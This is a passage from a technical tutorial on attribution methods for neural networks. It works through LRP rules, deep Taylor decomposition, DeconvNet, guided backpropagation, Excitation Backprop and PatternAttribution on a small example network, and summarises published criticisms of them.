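In every row the scores, the bias and the stabilizers add up to 3. Only the z⁺ rule assigns the full total to the inputs, but it ranks x₁ above x₂, while LRP-0 ranks x₂ first. The difference comes from h₂, which lowers the output. Since x₂ reduces h₂, it raises the output through h₂ as well as through h₁, and LRP-0 gives it a score of 1 for the effect through h₂. The z⁺ rule leaves out this effect because it assigns no relevance to h₂. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all rank x₂ first,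 as does setting one input to zero. The output falls from 3 to 0 without x₂, but only to 1 without x₁, because h₃ switches on at (0, 1) and contributes 1. A user who checked only the sum would therefore pick the one rule among LRP-0, ε and z⁺ that gets the order wrong. With the γ-rule, the order changes at a γ of about 0.27.

The exact sum for the z⁺ rule also depends on the bias of h₁ being negative. If a unit had contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of +1, a quarter of the relevance would go to the bias. Some versions of the rule leave positive biases out of the denominator, so they conserve the total whatever the biases are.

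The last row of the table shows that conserving the total does not limit the individual scores. With α = 2 and β = 1, the output unit turns its relevance of 3 into 6 for h₁ and −3 for h₂, so the sum of absolute values grows from 3 to 9. The next step turns the 6 into 12 for the inputs and −6 for the bias, and the −3 into −6 and 3, which raises the sum to 27. When every unit has contributions of both signs, this sum grows by a factor of α + β at each layer, although some of the messages cancel at the same unit. Bach and colleagues introduce the αβ-rule to stabilize the propagation without leaking relevance. The rule avoids leaking relevance into stabilizers, but the bias here absorbs −6, three times as much as under LRP-0.

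The scores can also sum to nearly f(x) when a lot of relevance has been absorbed along the way. With ε = 1, they sum to 2.625, much closer to f(x) = 3 than the LRP-0 sum of 5. But the bias absorbed −1 and the stabilizers absorbed 1.375, and these amounts largely cancel, leaving the sum only 0.375 short. Users who want to know how much was absorbed have to record it at each unit.

### Why users accept the loss

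The stabilizer matters most for units whose weighted sum is close to zero. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 has contributions of 10 and −9.9. The weighted sum is 0.1, so LRP-0 sends 100 to one input and −99 to the other. With ε = 1, these messages shrink to about 9.1 and −9, so the inputs receive a total of only about 0.1 and the stabilizer absorbs the other 0.9.

The problem is milder on ReLU networks than the formula suggests. When LRP-0 runs through the whole network, a unit's relevance is aⱼgⱼ, so it shrinks together with the weighted sum. Ancona and colleagues note that the ratio in their version of backpropagation therefore stays bounded even without a stabilizer. Cancellation can still occur, with two inputs receiving large scores of opposite sign from a unit that contributes little to the output.

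In deep networks, LRP-0 heatmaps are noisy because LRP-0 equals gradient times input. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, attribute the noise to gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients to become larger and more erratic with every added layer. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image classifier. With ε, they deliberately give up some relevance to improve the signal-to-noise ratio. When a unit's contributions nearly cancel, their weighted sum is small, so ε absorbs most of the unit's relevance and the heatmap becomes sparser.

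It is hard to test whether the cleaner map is also more accurate, because nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network. Eberle and colleagues therefore wrote a similarity function by hand, so that they knew which pairs of features mattered, and trained a network to reproduce it exactly. They explained the network with a version of LRP for pairs of features that uses the γ-rule. With γ = 0, this method reduces to multiplying second derivatives by the inputs. Larger values of γ gave better explanations. This is evidence that favouring positive contributions can improve accuracy as well as appearance, though it comes from an artificial task. They also prove that their method conserves the total exactly on ReLU networks whose biases are all zero, so here the scores improved without losing conservation.

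Users usually combine several rules in one network. For image classifiers, Samek and colleagues recommend the ε-rule in the fully connected layers near the output and in the topmost convolutional layers. In the lower convolutional layers, they prefer the γ-rule or the αβ-rule, which tend to give relevance to groups of pixels, because the many stacked layers make it hard to separate the positive and negative effects of a single pixel. The first layer needs its own rule because pixel values, unlike ReLU activations, have fixed upper and lower limits. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several activations, return all the relevance to that activation. Users merge batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations, into the neighbouring layer before the backward pass. Attention layers in transformers need further rules.

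With such a mixture, no single formula gives the missing amount. The stabilizers absorb relevance near the output, and biases can absorb it in every layer. Conservation is then a guideline for designing rules, which is why Samek and colleagues write that the scores sum only approximately to f(x).

### What sets the size of a score

An LRP score is the output multiplied by the shares along each route from the output to the feature, added up over all the routes. For x₂ under LRP-0, the route through h₁ has shares of 4/3 and 1/2, and the route through h₂ has shares of −1/3 and −1:

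R₂ = 3 · (4/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1) = 3 · (2/3 + 1/3) = 3

So the score depends on the size of the output and on how much each unit along the way contributed to the unit above it. The ε-rule also multiplies each share by |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε), which is near 1 when |zⱼ| is much larger than ε and near 0 when it is much smaller. With ε = 1, the factors are 3/4 at the output, 2/3 at h₁ and 1/2 at h₂. The route through h₁ gives x₂ a score of 2 under LRP-0 and 2 · 3/4 · 2/3 = 1 under the ε-rule.

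Because ε is a fixed number, its effect depends on the scale of the activations. At (2, 1) the stabilizers absorb 1.375 of an output of 3, or 46%. At (20, 10) the same ε absorbs about 1.98 of an output of 48, or 4%. Two inputs explained with the same settings can therefore lose different fractions of their totals, which makes their scores harder to compare. Raising ε to 10 at (2, 1) makes the stabilizers absorb almost the whole output, leaving scores of only 0.11 and 0.10, and reverses the order of the two features.

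There is no agreed way to choose ε. Arras and colleagues report that small values work well for networks that classify text, and that a large value tends to keep only the most salient factors. A recent study, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used 0.1 in every layer of a network with three hidden ReLU layers. The network forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations used in weather research as a standard example of chaos. The study calls 0.1 relatively large and justifies it by saying that results are smoother when units with small weighted sums have less influence. In the example network at (2, 1), this value would give scores of 1.93 and 2.72, with 0.19 going to the stabilizers, which is only slightly different from the LRP-0 result.

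In the study, the ε-rule's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input over 500 states of the system. The choice of rule mattered far more than the stabilizer. Replacing the ε-rule with the z⁺ rule in just one layer lowered the correlation to 0.68, or to 0.50 for absolute sizes alone. Using the γ-rule in that layer instead left the correlation at 0.95.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* also compared the scores with a reference computed from the Lorenz equations themselves, and the z⁺ rule again agreed least. But this reference favours rules that stay close to LRP-0, because it multiplies each variable by the true derivative of the forecast, which is gradient times input with the physics in place of the network. The study's general argument against the z⁺ rule is better founded. Weather depends on a balance between opposing influences, and a rule that ignores the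 negative ones cannot show this balance. According to the study, such a rule is suitable for extreme events such as heatwaves, where the aim is to find what drives the temperature up.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

In 2017, Grégoire Montavon and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition, which derives the rules described so far from a standard approximation in calculus. This gives a common justification for what otherwise looks like a collection of practical fixes.

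A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function at x from its value and slopes at a nearby point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃)

If x̃ is a root point, where f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum add up to f(x) and can serve as scores. This does not work well when a deep network is expanded in a single step. A root point may be hard to find, and the nearest one may look just like the original image, so the differences xᵢ − x̃ᵢ explain little. The gradient is also noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids these difficulties by expanding one unit at a time.

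To do this, it treats the relevance of a unit as its activation times a constant, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. The relevance is then zero wherever the unit's weighted sum is zero, and the root point only has to satisfy that simple condition. Many points do, so one chooses a direction v and moves from the actual activations a against it until the weighted sum vanishes:

ã = a − t·v, with t = zⱼ / Σₖ wₖⱼvₖ

Inserting this point in the Taylor expansion gives the messages

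Rᵢ←ⱼ = (wᵢⱼvᵢ / Σₖ wₖⱼvₖ) · Rⱼ

which add up to Rⱼ for every direction v. To obtain the z⁺ rule, set vᵢ = aᵢ where the weight is positive and vᵢ = 0 elsewhere. This reduces the activations that support the unit and leaves the others as they are. The numerator becomes the positive contribution of unit i and the denominator the sum of all positive contributions from the layer below. The bias does not appear in the denominator, so this version conserves the total exactly.

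In the example network, h₁ has two positive weights, so the search starts at (2, 1) and moves straight towards the origin. It stops at (2/3, 1/3), where x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0. The differences from the input are 4/3 and 2/3, and because both weights are 1, these are also the terms of the expansion. They sum to 2, the activation of h₁. Since h₁ has a relevance of 3 under the z⁺ rule, the constant is 3/2 and the messages are 2 and 1, as in the table.

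The same reasoning explains the relevance that LRP-0 loses. Samek and colleagues give LRP-0 a reference point that approaches the origin, which they consider too far from the actual data. The weighted sum of h₁ at the origin is −1 rather than 0, so the origin is not a root point. The expansion leaves this −1 unassigned, and multiplying it by the constant 4/2 = 2 gives the −2 at the bias. For the ε-rule, the reference point is the activation vector multiplied by ε/(aⱼ + ε). At h₁ with ε = 1, that factor is 1/3, which gives (2/3, 1/3) again. The bias and stabilizer of h₁ therefore absorb −1 and 1, which cancel.

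Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examine whether this theory supports the rules. A ReLU network is linear only within limited regions of its input space. The gradient is constant inside a region and can change abruptly across a border. A first-order expansion is therefore exact if the root point and the input are in the same region, but otherwise its error has no limit. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer doesn't allow root points that a single expansion would forbid, because the permitted region for each root point is never larger than the region of the network above it.

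Sixt and Landgraf then distinguish two ways of choosing the root points. If each root point stays the same when the activations change slightly, the method reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point, which is nearly gradient times input, the noisy method it was meant to improve on. If the root point moves with the activations, as it does in the z⁺ rule, its derivative enters the scores of the layer below. The theory does not restrict this derivative, so a suitable choice could produce any scores at all. They conclude that a theory able to justify every explanation is insufficient, and contrast it with the Shapley value, which a small set of axioms determines uniquely.

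They also tested whether the usual rules keep their root points in the right region. The network had three layers of ten units each, random weights and no positive biases, and they computed root points for 1,000 random inputs. For the γ-rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, where the theory requires 100%. About 14% produced the same network output as the input, so the step from root point to input explained no change in the output. No rule they tested reached 100%. Having the same gradient is necessary for being in the same region but not sufficient, so the shares in the right region may be lower still. Since the network was untrained, the test gives little evidence of how often the condition fails in practice, but one such network is enough to refute a general guarantee.

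The theory's defenders rely on the factor cⱼ being approximately constant. Samek and colleagues argue that cⱼ depends only weakly on the activations, because the dependence passes through two nested sums. Eberle and colleagues also state that it is approximately constant near the input. This partly answers one of Sixt and Landgraf's objections, since they accept that cⱼ can be roughly constant as long as the root point stays in the same linear region. However, their experiment shows that the root point is often outside that region. The argument also doesn't address the free choice of root points, which is a more serious problem because every direction v conserves the total equally well.

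The rules remain usable despite these objections. LRP-0 and the z⁺ rule still compute what their formulas state, and tests like the one by Eberle and colleagues can still give reasons to prefer one over another. But the fact that a rule can be derived by deep Taylor decomposition is not a reason to trust a particular heatmap, especially since repeated use of the z⁺ rule in deep networks can make the heatmap almost independent of the class it is supposed to explain. Sixt and Landgraf point out that a 2019 overview by Montavon and colleagues leaves the choice of rules partly to the user, who should consider which kind of explanation people find easiest to understand. The size of an LRP score therefore depends partly on what people find easy to understand.

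## Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation: scores as a projected pattern

LRP is designed to conserve a total but loses part of it. DeconvNet has no such total, because it was designed to show what pattern a unit responds to, which doesn't require dividing up an output.

DeconvNet was made for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. These networks apply small grids of weights, called filters, at every position of the image. Each filter produces a feature map, whose units respond to the same pattern at different places. First-layer filters act on pixels, so they can be viewed as small images, but filters in higher layers act on other feature maps. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) therefore looked for a way to show which input pattern caused a given activation in a higher layer.

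### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

The method begins with an ordinary forward pass. The user picks one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and sends the result down towards the pixels. Each layer applies up to three operations:

- Unpooling: Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small region, so it has no exact inverse. DeconvNet records the position of each maximum in a "switch" during the forward pass. If a region held the activations 1, 5, 0 and 2, a signal of 3 from above goes to the second position, and the other positions receive zero.
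- Rectification: Negative signals become zero. Zeiler and Fergus justify this by pointing out that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either.
- Transposed filtering: Each unit sends its signal to the units that feed it, multiplied by the weights of the forward pass. A unit with the signal r and the filter (w₁, w₂, w₃) adds rw₁, rw₂ and rw₃ to three positions below, which is a copy of the filter scaled by r.

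Filtering comes last, so the final pixel values can be negative.

The unit h₁ of the example network shows how this differs from dividing the activation among the inputs. At (2, 1), h₁ has an activation of 2 and both its weights are 1, so DeconvNet projects the activation to (2, 2). Gradient times input gives scores of (2, 1), which add up to the activation of 2 once the bias of −1 is included. DeconvNet's scores depend only on the activation and the filter, which weights the two inputs equally, so they would be the same at (1, 2) or (3, 0), where the activation is also 2. The scores from gradient times input depend on how much each feature contributed at the given input.

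Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each feature map, they displayed projections of the nine strongest activations on the validation images, next to the image patches that had caused them. The patches for one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map responded to grass in the background. They also examined an earlier network and found that its first-layer filters covered the middle frequencies poorly and that its second layer contained artefacts from moving the filters four pixels at a time. With smaller filters and two-pixel steps, the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 16.5% of the validation images, down from 18.2%. Neither use of the projections required their pixel values to add up to a particular total.

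### Three rules for a ReLU

Running DeconvNet is almost the same as computing a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compared the two layer by layer in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Both use the transposed filter at a convolution, and both send the signal through max pooling to the position of the maximum, which DeconvNet records as a switch. Their layer rules differ only at the ReLU, where the gradient passes if the unit was active in the forward pass, while DeconvNet's signal passes if the signal itself is positive. The seed, the number that starts the backward pass, can also differ, since it is 1 for a gradient, whereas Zeiler and Fergus start from the activation.

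Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two conditions in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They had trained a network without max-pooling, so DeconvNet had no switches to use. DeconvNet produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognizable structure for higher ones. They argue that this is because units in higher layers respond to many versions of an object, so no single pattern represents them all, and a useful picture has to be tied to a particular image. Guided backpropagation does this by passing a signal back through a unit only if that unit was active in the forward pass. It also keeps DeconvNet's clipping, which excludes units that lower the activation under study.

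To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the larger filter steps with max-pooling after training, which supplied the missing switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Adding pooling only after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner images. They judged the images by eye, so the comparison concerns image quality and not accuracy.

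In the three rules, R is the signal that reaches a ReLU from above, and z is the ReLU's weighted sum in the forward pass. In the example network at (2, 1), a seed of 3 sends 3 · 2 = 6 to h₁, 3 · (−1) = −3 to h₂ and 3 · 1 = 3 to h₃. The table shows what each rule lets through and the resulting scores.

| Method | R continues if | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | 6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
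| DeconvNet | R > 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation differ because of h₃, which is inactive and contributes nothing to the output. DeconvNet still passes the signal of 3 back through h₃'s weights of −1 and 1, which subtracts 3 from x₁'s score and adds 3 to x₂'s. Guided backpropagation blocks this signal, so only h₁ remains, and it contributes equally to both scores.

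Both pairs of scores sum to 12, four times the output. The sums are equal only because the two weights of h₃ add to zero. If h₃ were ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁), it would still be inactive at (2, 1) and the output would still be 3, but DeconvNet would give 0 and 9, while guided backpropagation would still give 6 and 6.

DeconvNet's agreement with the gradient is also a coincidence. The gradient passes −3 through h₂, whose weights are 1 and −1, and DeconvNet passes 3 through h₃, whose weights are −1 and 1, which has the same effect on the scores. The two methods disagree at (0, 0.5), where only h₃ is active. The output there is 0.5 and the gradient is (−1, 1), so raising x₁ lowers the output. DeconvNet, started from 0.5, still gives x₁ a positive score of 0.5 because it sends a signal through the inactive h₁.

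Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write one layer of guided backpropagation as

r_below = Wᵀ [M r_above]⁺

where W contains the layer's weights, M sets the signals at inactive units to zero, and ⁺ does the same to negative signals. DeconvNet leaves out M. As they point out, the clipping means that the backward pass is no longer linear. At (2, 1) with a seed of 1, guided backpropagation gives (1, −1) for the output h₂ and (0, 0) for the output −h₂. The two outputs add up to zero at every input, but their scores don't, so the method violates the additivity axiom behind the Shapley value.

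The clipping also makes guided backpropagation violate implementation invariance. If direct connections replace h₂ and h₃, as described earlier, no ReLU blocks the backward signal there. The connections add −3 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, which changes the scores from (6, 6) to (3, 9) even though both networks have the same gradient.

### What sets the size of a score

For a positive seed s, the score of a feature under either method is

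φᵢ = s · Σ_paths (product of the weights along the path)

where the sum runs over all paths from the feature to the output whose hidden units let the signal through. For x₂ under DeconvNet, the paths through h₁ and h₃ give 3 · (2 · 1 + 1 · 1) = 9.

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the surviving paths more simply.

The 2023 paper, which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, states that a pixel stands out only if some path connects it to the output through active units and positive derivatives alone. A positive score requires such a path, but one path isn't enough, because clipping acts on the summed signal at each unit and the last step isn't clipped. Suppose h₃ had an output weight of 3 and the input were (1, 2), which activates both h₁ and h₃. With a seed of 1, x₁ would receive 2 through h₁ and −3 through h₃, for a score of −1.

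The feature's own value does not appear in the formula. A black pixel can therefore have a large score, whereas Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives it zero. The model's output doesn't appear in the formula either, unless the user chooses it as the seed.

DeconvNet scores have different units from the model's output, so they don't divide it among the inputs. Take a model that predicts the price of a house in dollars from its floor area and its age. With a seed of 1, multiplying the weights along a path gives dollars per square metre for the area and dollars per year for the age, which can't be added. With the predicted price as the seed, the scores are in squared dollars per square metre and squared dollars per year. LRP also starts from f(x), but it multiplies by shares, which have no unit, so its scores stay in dollars. The pixels of an image all have the same unit, so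 their DeconvNet scores can be added, but the sum is still not in units of the output.

Rescaling the output reveals the same problem. Doubling the output weights of the example network to 4, −2 and 2 doubles the output to 6. Complete scores, LRP scores and DeconvNet's scores with a seed of 1 also double. With the output as the seed, DeconvNet's scores become (12, 36), four times the earlier (3, 9), because both the seed and the weights have doubled. Multiplying the output by any number c multiplies these scores by c², so reversing the sign of the output leaves them unchanged.

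In a network without pooling, the input affects DeconvNet's map only through the seed. The example network has the pattern (1, 3) at every input with a positive output. The scores are (3, 9) at (2, 1), where the output is 3, and (48, 144) at (20, 10), where it is 48. They always sum to four times the output, so dividing them by 4 would make them sum to f(x), but the pattern would still be the same at all these inputs. With pooling, the switches add information about the image. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016) write in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* that DeconvNet apparently uses such information only in the switches and the classifier output. They call the relation between its scores and f(x) unclear, because the method discards negative evidence and doesn't normalize. For a given set of switches and a positive seed, however, the scores are the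 seed times a fixed pattern of weights.

Viewers rarely see the size of the scores anyway. For their gradient maps, Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values, keep the largest of a pixel's three colour channels, and average the maps from ten cropped and reflected versions of the image. Without their signs, the displayed numbers could not add up to a change in output even if the original ones did. Zeiler and Fergus say they enhanced the colour contrast in a figure showing how features develop during training, but neither they nor Springenberg and colleagues give a general scale for their projections. Sixt and colleagues call the scaling of such maps irrelevant because users normalize them before display. Dividing each map by its largest value turns both (3, 9) and (48, 144) into (1/3, 1), which removes the factor of 16 between them.

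### Recovering the image instead of explaining the class

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the maps mostly show a partial copy of the input image. Because the maps are sharp and often show a recognizable object, readers may take them as the network's reasons for choosing a class. The paper's evidence starts with untrained networks.

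They analyse a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. All weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. At each image patch, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that are active on the patch and have a positive output weight. A filter is active if its weighted sum over the patch is positive, so the active filters point partly in the direction of the patch. Their components perpendicular to the patch are as often negative as positive, so they cancel. The average of the active filters therefore looks like the patch, and the overlapping patches together reproduce the image. The class affects only which random output weights are used, and their positive parts have nearly the same average for every class.

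Both conditions are needed. The plain gradient keeps only active filters, but it multiplies them by output weights of both signs, so the copies cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet keeps only positive output weights, but it includes inactive filters, which point away from the patch and cancel the active ones. With max-pooling, DeconvNet behaves much more like guided backpropagation, because a switch usually points to an active unit. The match is imperfect because a switch can point to an inactive unit when nothing in its region is active, and active units that are not the maximum receive no signal. Nie and colleagues suggest this might explain the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet images.

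Their proof also gives the size of the map before normalization. With N filters of size p and patches of roughly equal length C (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values), guided backpropagation with a seed of 1 gives approximately

φ ≈ (N c² p / 2πC) · x

The network's output doesn't appear in this formula. Doubling the number of filters doubles the map, but the typical size of the output grows only by a factor of about 1.4, because its positive and negative terms partly cancel. Doubling the brightness of the image doubles both x and C, which leaves the map unchanged although the output doubles. The size of the map therefore depends more on the width of the network than on its prediction.

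Nie and colleagues tested the theory on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation showed the cat, while DeconvNet and the gradient gave noise. Adding max-pooling made the cat visible with DeconvNet too. Filter size also matters, because reproducing a small patch takes fewer random filters than reproducing a whole image. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, tested on a reduced image, gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

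They then tested VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with 16 layers of weights. With random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the fine detail of the image, but with trained weights they kept only parts of it. Nie and colleagues' explanation is that many first-layer filters learn to detect edges, so patches without edges activate few units and drop out. The trained map therefore contains information about the network, because it shows which parts of the image pass through the convolutional layers.

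The projected pattern contains much less information about the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and measured the distance between their maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both the random and the trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed. Guided backpropagation also gave almost the same map whether the fully connected layers had random or trained weights. Sixt and colleagues later found that many other modified backward rules were similarly insensitive to the upper layers.

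A large distance between two maps shows that a method responds to the choice of class, but not that it responds correctly. The gradient of a random network also differs greatly between classes, even though it is only noise. A very small distance is more informative, because a map that is nearly the same for every class can't explain why the network scored one class highest.

The theory is less convincing for trained networks than for random ones. Nie and colleagues argue that all units in the first fully connected layer lead back to nearly the same map, so how a class combines them matters little. They support this with histograms of the weights of two randomly chosen units, which look very similar. But two units can have the same distribution of weights and still have their large weights on different inputs. The measured distances between maps are better evidence for their conclusion than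 this argument.

### A feature that matters and scores zero

Clipping can also remove a feature from the map entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows this with a network that served earlier to compare Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

With x₁ = 3, the output falls from 2 to 1 as x₂ rises from 0 to 1. The signal passed back to ReLU(x₂) is negative, so DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both block it and give x₂ a score of zero. With a seed of 1, the scores at (3, 1) are (1, 0), while the gradient is (1, −1).

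This violates the paper's Sensitivity(a) axiom, which says that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must have a nonzero score. Completeness implies the axiom, because the only feature that changed must receive the whole change in output. For the baseline (3, 0) and the input (3, 1), a complete method that gives unchanged features zero assigns −1 to x₂. The paper's main text attributes the failure to both methods passing signals only through active ReLUs, but DeconvNet doesn't do this. The counterexample still holds, because both methods block the negative signal to x₂.

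The zero for x₂ is defensible, because Zeiler and Fergus meant DeconvNet to show what excites a unit, and x₂ only inhibits this one. But clipping can also remove features that excite a unit. In the function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. The effect passes through two negative weights, one into the ReLU and one out of it. Both methods block the signal at the ReLU and give x a score of zero whenever the output is positive, even though x is the only thing that excites the unit. In the example network, guided backpropagation also leaves out the effect of x₂ through h₂, as the z⁺ rule does.

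Zeiler and Fergus also make claims that go somewhat beyond the reply. They write that structures in the projected image are "weighted according to their contribution" to the activation, and that the projections implicitly show which parts of an image help distinguish classes. The first claim requires the size of a score to depend in some way on the size of a contribution. But in the example network, DeconvNet moves 3 from x₁ to x₂ through h₃, which contributes nothing.

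They did test whether the projections identify the right region. They moved a grey square across three images and recorded the total activity of the strongest feature map in the fifth layer. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. This result supports using the method to locate what a feature map responds to, but it doesn't test the relative sizes of the pixel values. It also concerns a feature map rather than the class, and the two can depend on different parts of an image. In one of the images, the strongest feature map responded to people's faces, while the probability of the correct class depended mainly on the dog.

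## Scores that measure probability, signal or class contrast

LRP distributes the output among the inputs, while DeconvNet's scores depend on the seed and the weights. Scores from later backward methods instead represent probabilities, parts of an estimated signal, or differences between the evidence for and against a class.

### Excitation Backprop: the probability of winning

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) wanted to locate objects in images with a classifier trained on labels that gave the objects' names but not their positions. Their method, Excitation Backprop, returns a probability distribution over positions.

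The probabilities come from a random walk. It starts at the output unit of the class and moves down one layer at a time. From unit j, it goes to unit i below with probability

P(i | j) = aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺

where w⁺ is the positive part of a weight. Zhang and colleagues call the chosen unit the winner, after a model of visual attention in which units compete. A unit's score is the probability that the walk passes through it:

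P(i) = Σⱼ P(i | j) P(j)

Each step leads to exactly one unit, so the scores in a layer sum to 1.

The fraction in the first formula is the same as in the z⁺ rule, so Excitation Backprop is the z⁺ rule with a seed of 1 instead of f(x). In the example network at (2, 1), h₂ has a negative output weight and h₃ is off, so the walk always goes to h₁, and from there to x₁ with probability 2/3 or x₂ with probability 1/3. Multiplying these probabilities by the output of 3 gives 2 and 1, the z⁺ scores found earlier. At (20, 10) the output is 48 and the z⁺ scores are 32 and 16, but the probabilities are still 2/3 and 1/3. The probabilities show each input's share of the support for an output, not the amount of support. They also don't measure how likely the classifier is to be right or how likely a feature is to matter.

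The match is exact only when the z⁺ rule leaves positive biases out of the denominator, as Zhang and colleagues do. The formula in *Playing the network backward* includes them, so the walk can end at a bias, although the paper calls the two rules the same.

The total in Excitation Backprop can also drop when a unit gets no positive input from the layer below. At (1, 0), only h₂ is active and the output is −1. Zhang and colleagues set the probabilities to zero in such cases, so the scores sum to 0. The method also requires non-negative activations. Pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, so Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate layer and sum the probabilities across its feature maps at each position. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) points out that the sum stays the same from layer to layer, so such a map is still a full distribution.

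### PatternAttribution: separating the signal from the distractor

Excitation Backprop treats every active unit with a positive weight as support. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, argue that weights are a poor guide to where the information is, even in a linear model. Their example has two features, which combine a signal s with a distractor d:

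x = s · (1, 0) + d · (1, 1)

One microphone might record a voice, s, and a background hum, while a second records only the hum. To output the voice, y = s, a model can subtract the second recording, x₂, from the first, x₁, so its weights are w = (1, −1). The second weight is not zero, even though x₂ contains none of the voice.

With s = 2 and d = 3, the input is (5, 3) and the output is 2. Gradient times input gives scores of 5 and −3, which sum to 2, as completeness with a zero baseline requires. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same scores because the model is linear. But the score of 5 is 2 from the signal plus 3 from the distractor, and the −3 comes entirely from the distractor. The distractor's parts cancel in the sum but remain visible in the heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues think this causes the noise in LRP-0 maps.

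To remove the distractor, they estimate from data the direction in which the input changes along with the output. They call this direction the pattern:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

If the voice and the hum vary independently, only x₁ varies together with y, and the pattern is (1, 0). PatternAttribution then gives each feature the score

φᵢ = wᵢaᵢy

which is 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. A companion method, PatternNet, leaves out the weight and returns the estimated signal ay, which is also (2, 0) here. The two would differ if the first microphone recorded everything at twice the scale. Its weight would then be ½, and PatternNet would give (4, 0), while PatternAttribution would still give (2, 0). PatternNet's scores are in the units of the input and PatternAttribution's are in the units of the output.

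For a single linear unit, PatternAttribution's scores always sum to y, because

w · a = cov(w · x, y) / var(y) = 1

Adding a bias to the unit does not change the covariance, so PatternAttribution's scores still sum to the full output y, while gradient times input leaves out the bias.

This sum does not determine the direction, because any direction u gives scores that sum to y when u is scaled so that w · u = 1. Kindermans and colleagues argue that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation implicitly assume that the signal lies in the direction of the weights. The table compares this assumption with two others.

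| Assumed signal | Estimated signal | Remainder of the input | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input | (5, 3) | (0, 0) | (5, −3) |
| Direction of the weights | (1, −1) | (4, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Pattern | (2, 0) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) |

All three pairs of scores sum to 2. To choose between directions, Kindermans and colleagues require that no linear function of the remainder be correlated with y. The pattern meets this requirement because its remainder is only the distractor. With the direction of the weights, both entries of the remainder equal s/2 + d, so they still rise with the voice. The requirement alone would also allow the whole input to be treated as signal, because then nothing remains. Kindermans and colleagues rule this out by allowing only one direction per linear unit.

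A ReLU needs to filter out the distractor only when it is active. Its pattern a₊ therefore comes from the inputs that activate it:

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w · (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]))

Here y is the unit's weighted sum, E is the average over all training inputs, and E₊ is the average over those with y > 0. The denominator again makes w · a₊ equal to 1.

### Conservation in a deep network

PatternAttribution's backward pass starts from the output value and works like a gradient computation in which wᵢaᵢ replaces each weight wᵢ. Since these products sum to 1, every active unit passes on exactly what it receives. Relevance can still disappear because the pattern describes the training data rather than the current input, so a unit may send relevance to a lower unit that is off, where the ReLU blocks it. LRP-0 gives such a unit no relevance, because it multiplies each share by the lower unit's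 activation.

Suppose the training data for the example network consist of (2, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, with outputs of 3 and 5. The activation of h₁ is 2 for both inputs, so the output unit's pattern is (0, −½, ½). Multiplying it by the output weights gives shares of 0, ½ and ½. At (2, 1), the output of 3 is split equally between h₂ and h₃, but h₃ is off, so its 1.5 is lost. The pattern of h₂ is (2, 1), which gives shares of 2 and −1. The final scores are therefore 3 and −1.5, which sum to 1.5, half the output. Sixt and colleagues write the rule without the ReLU's block, which gives scores of 1.5 and 1.5, with a sum of 3.

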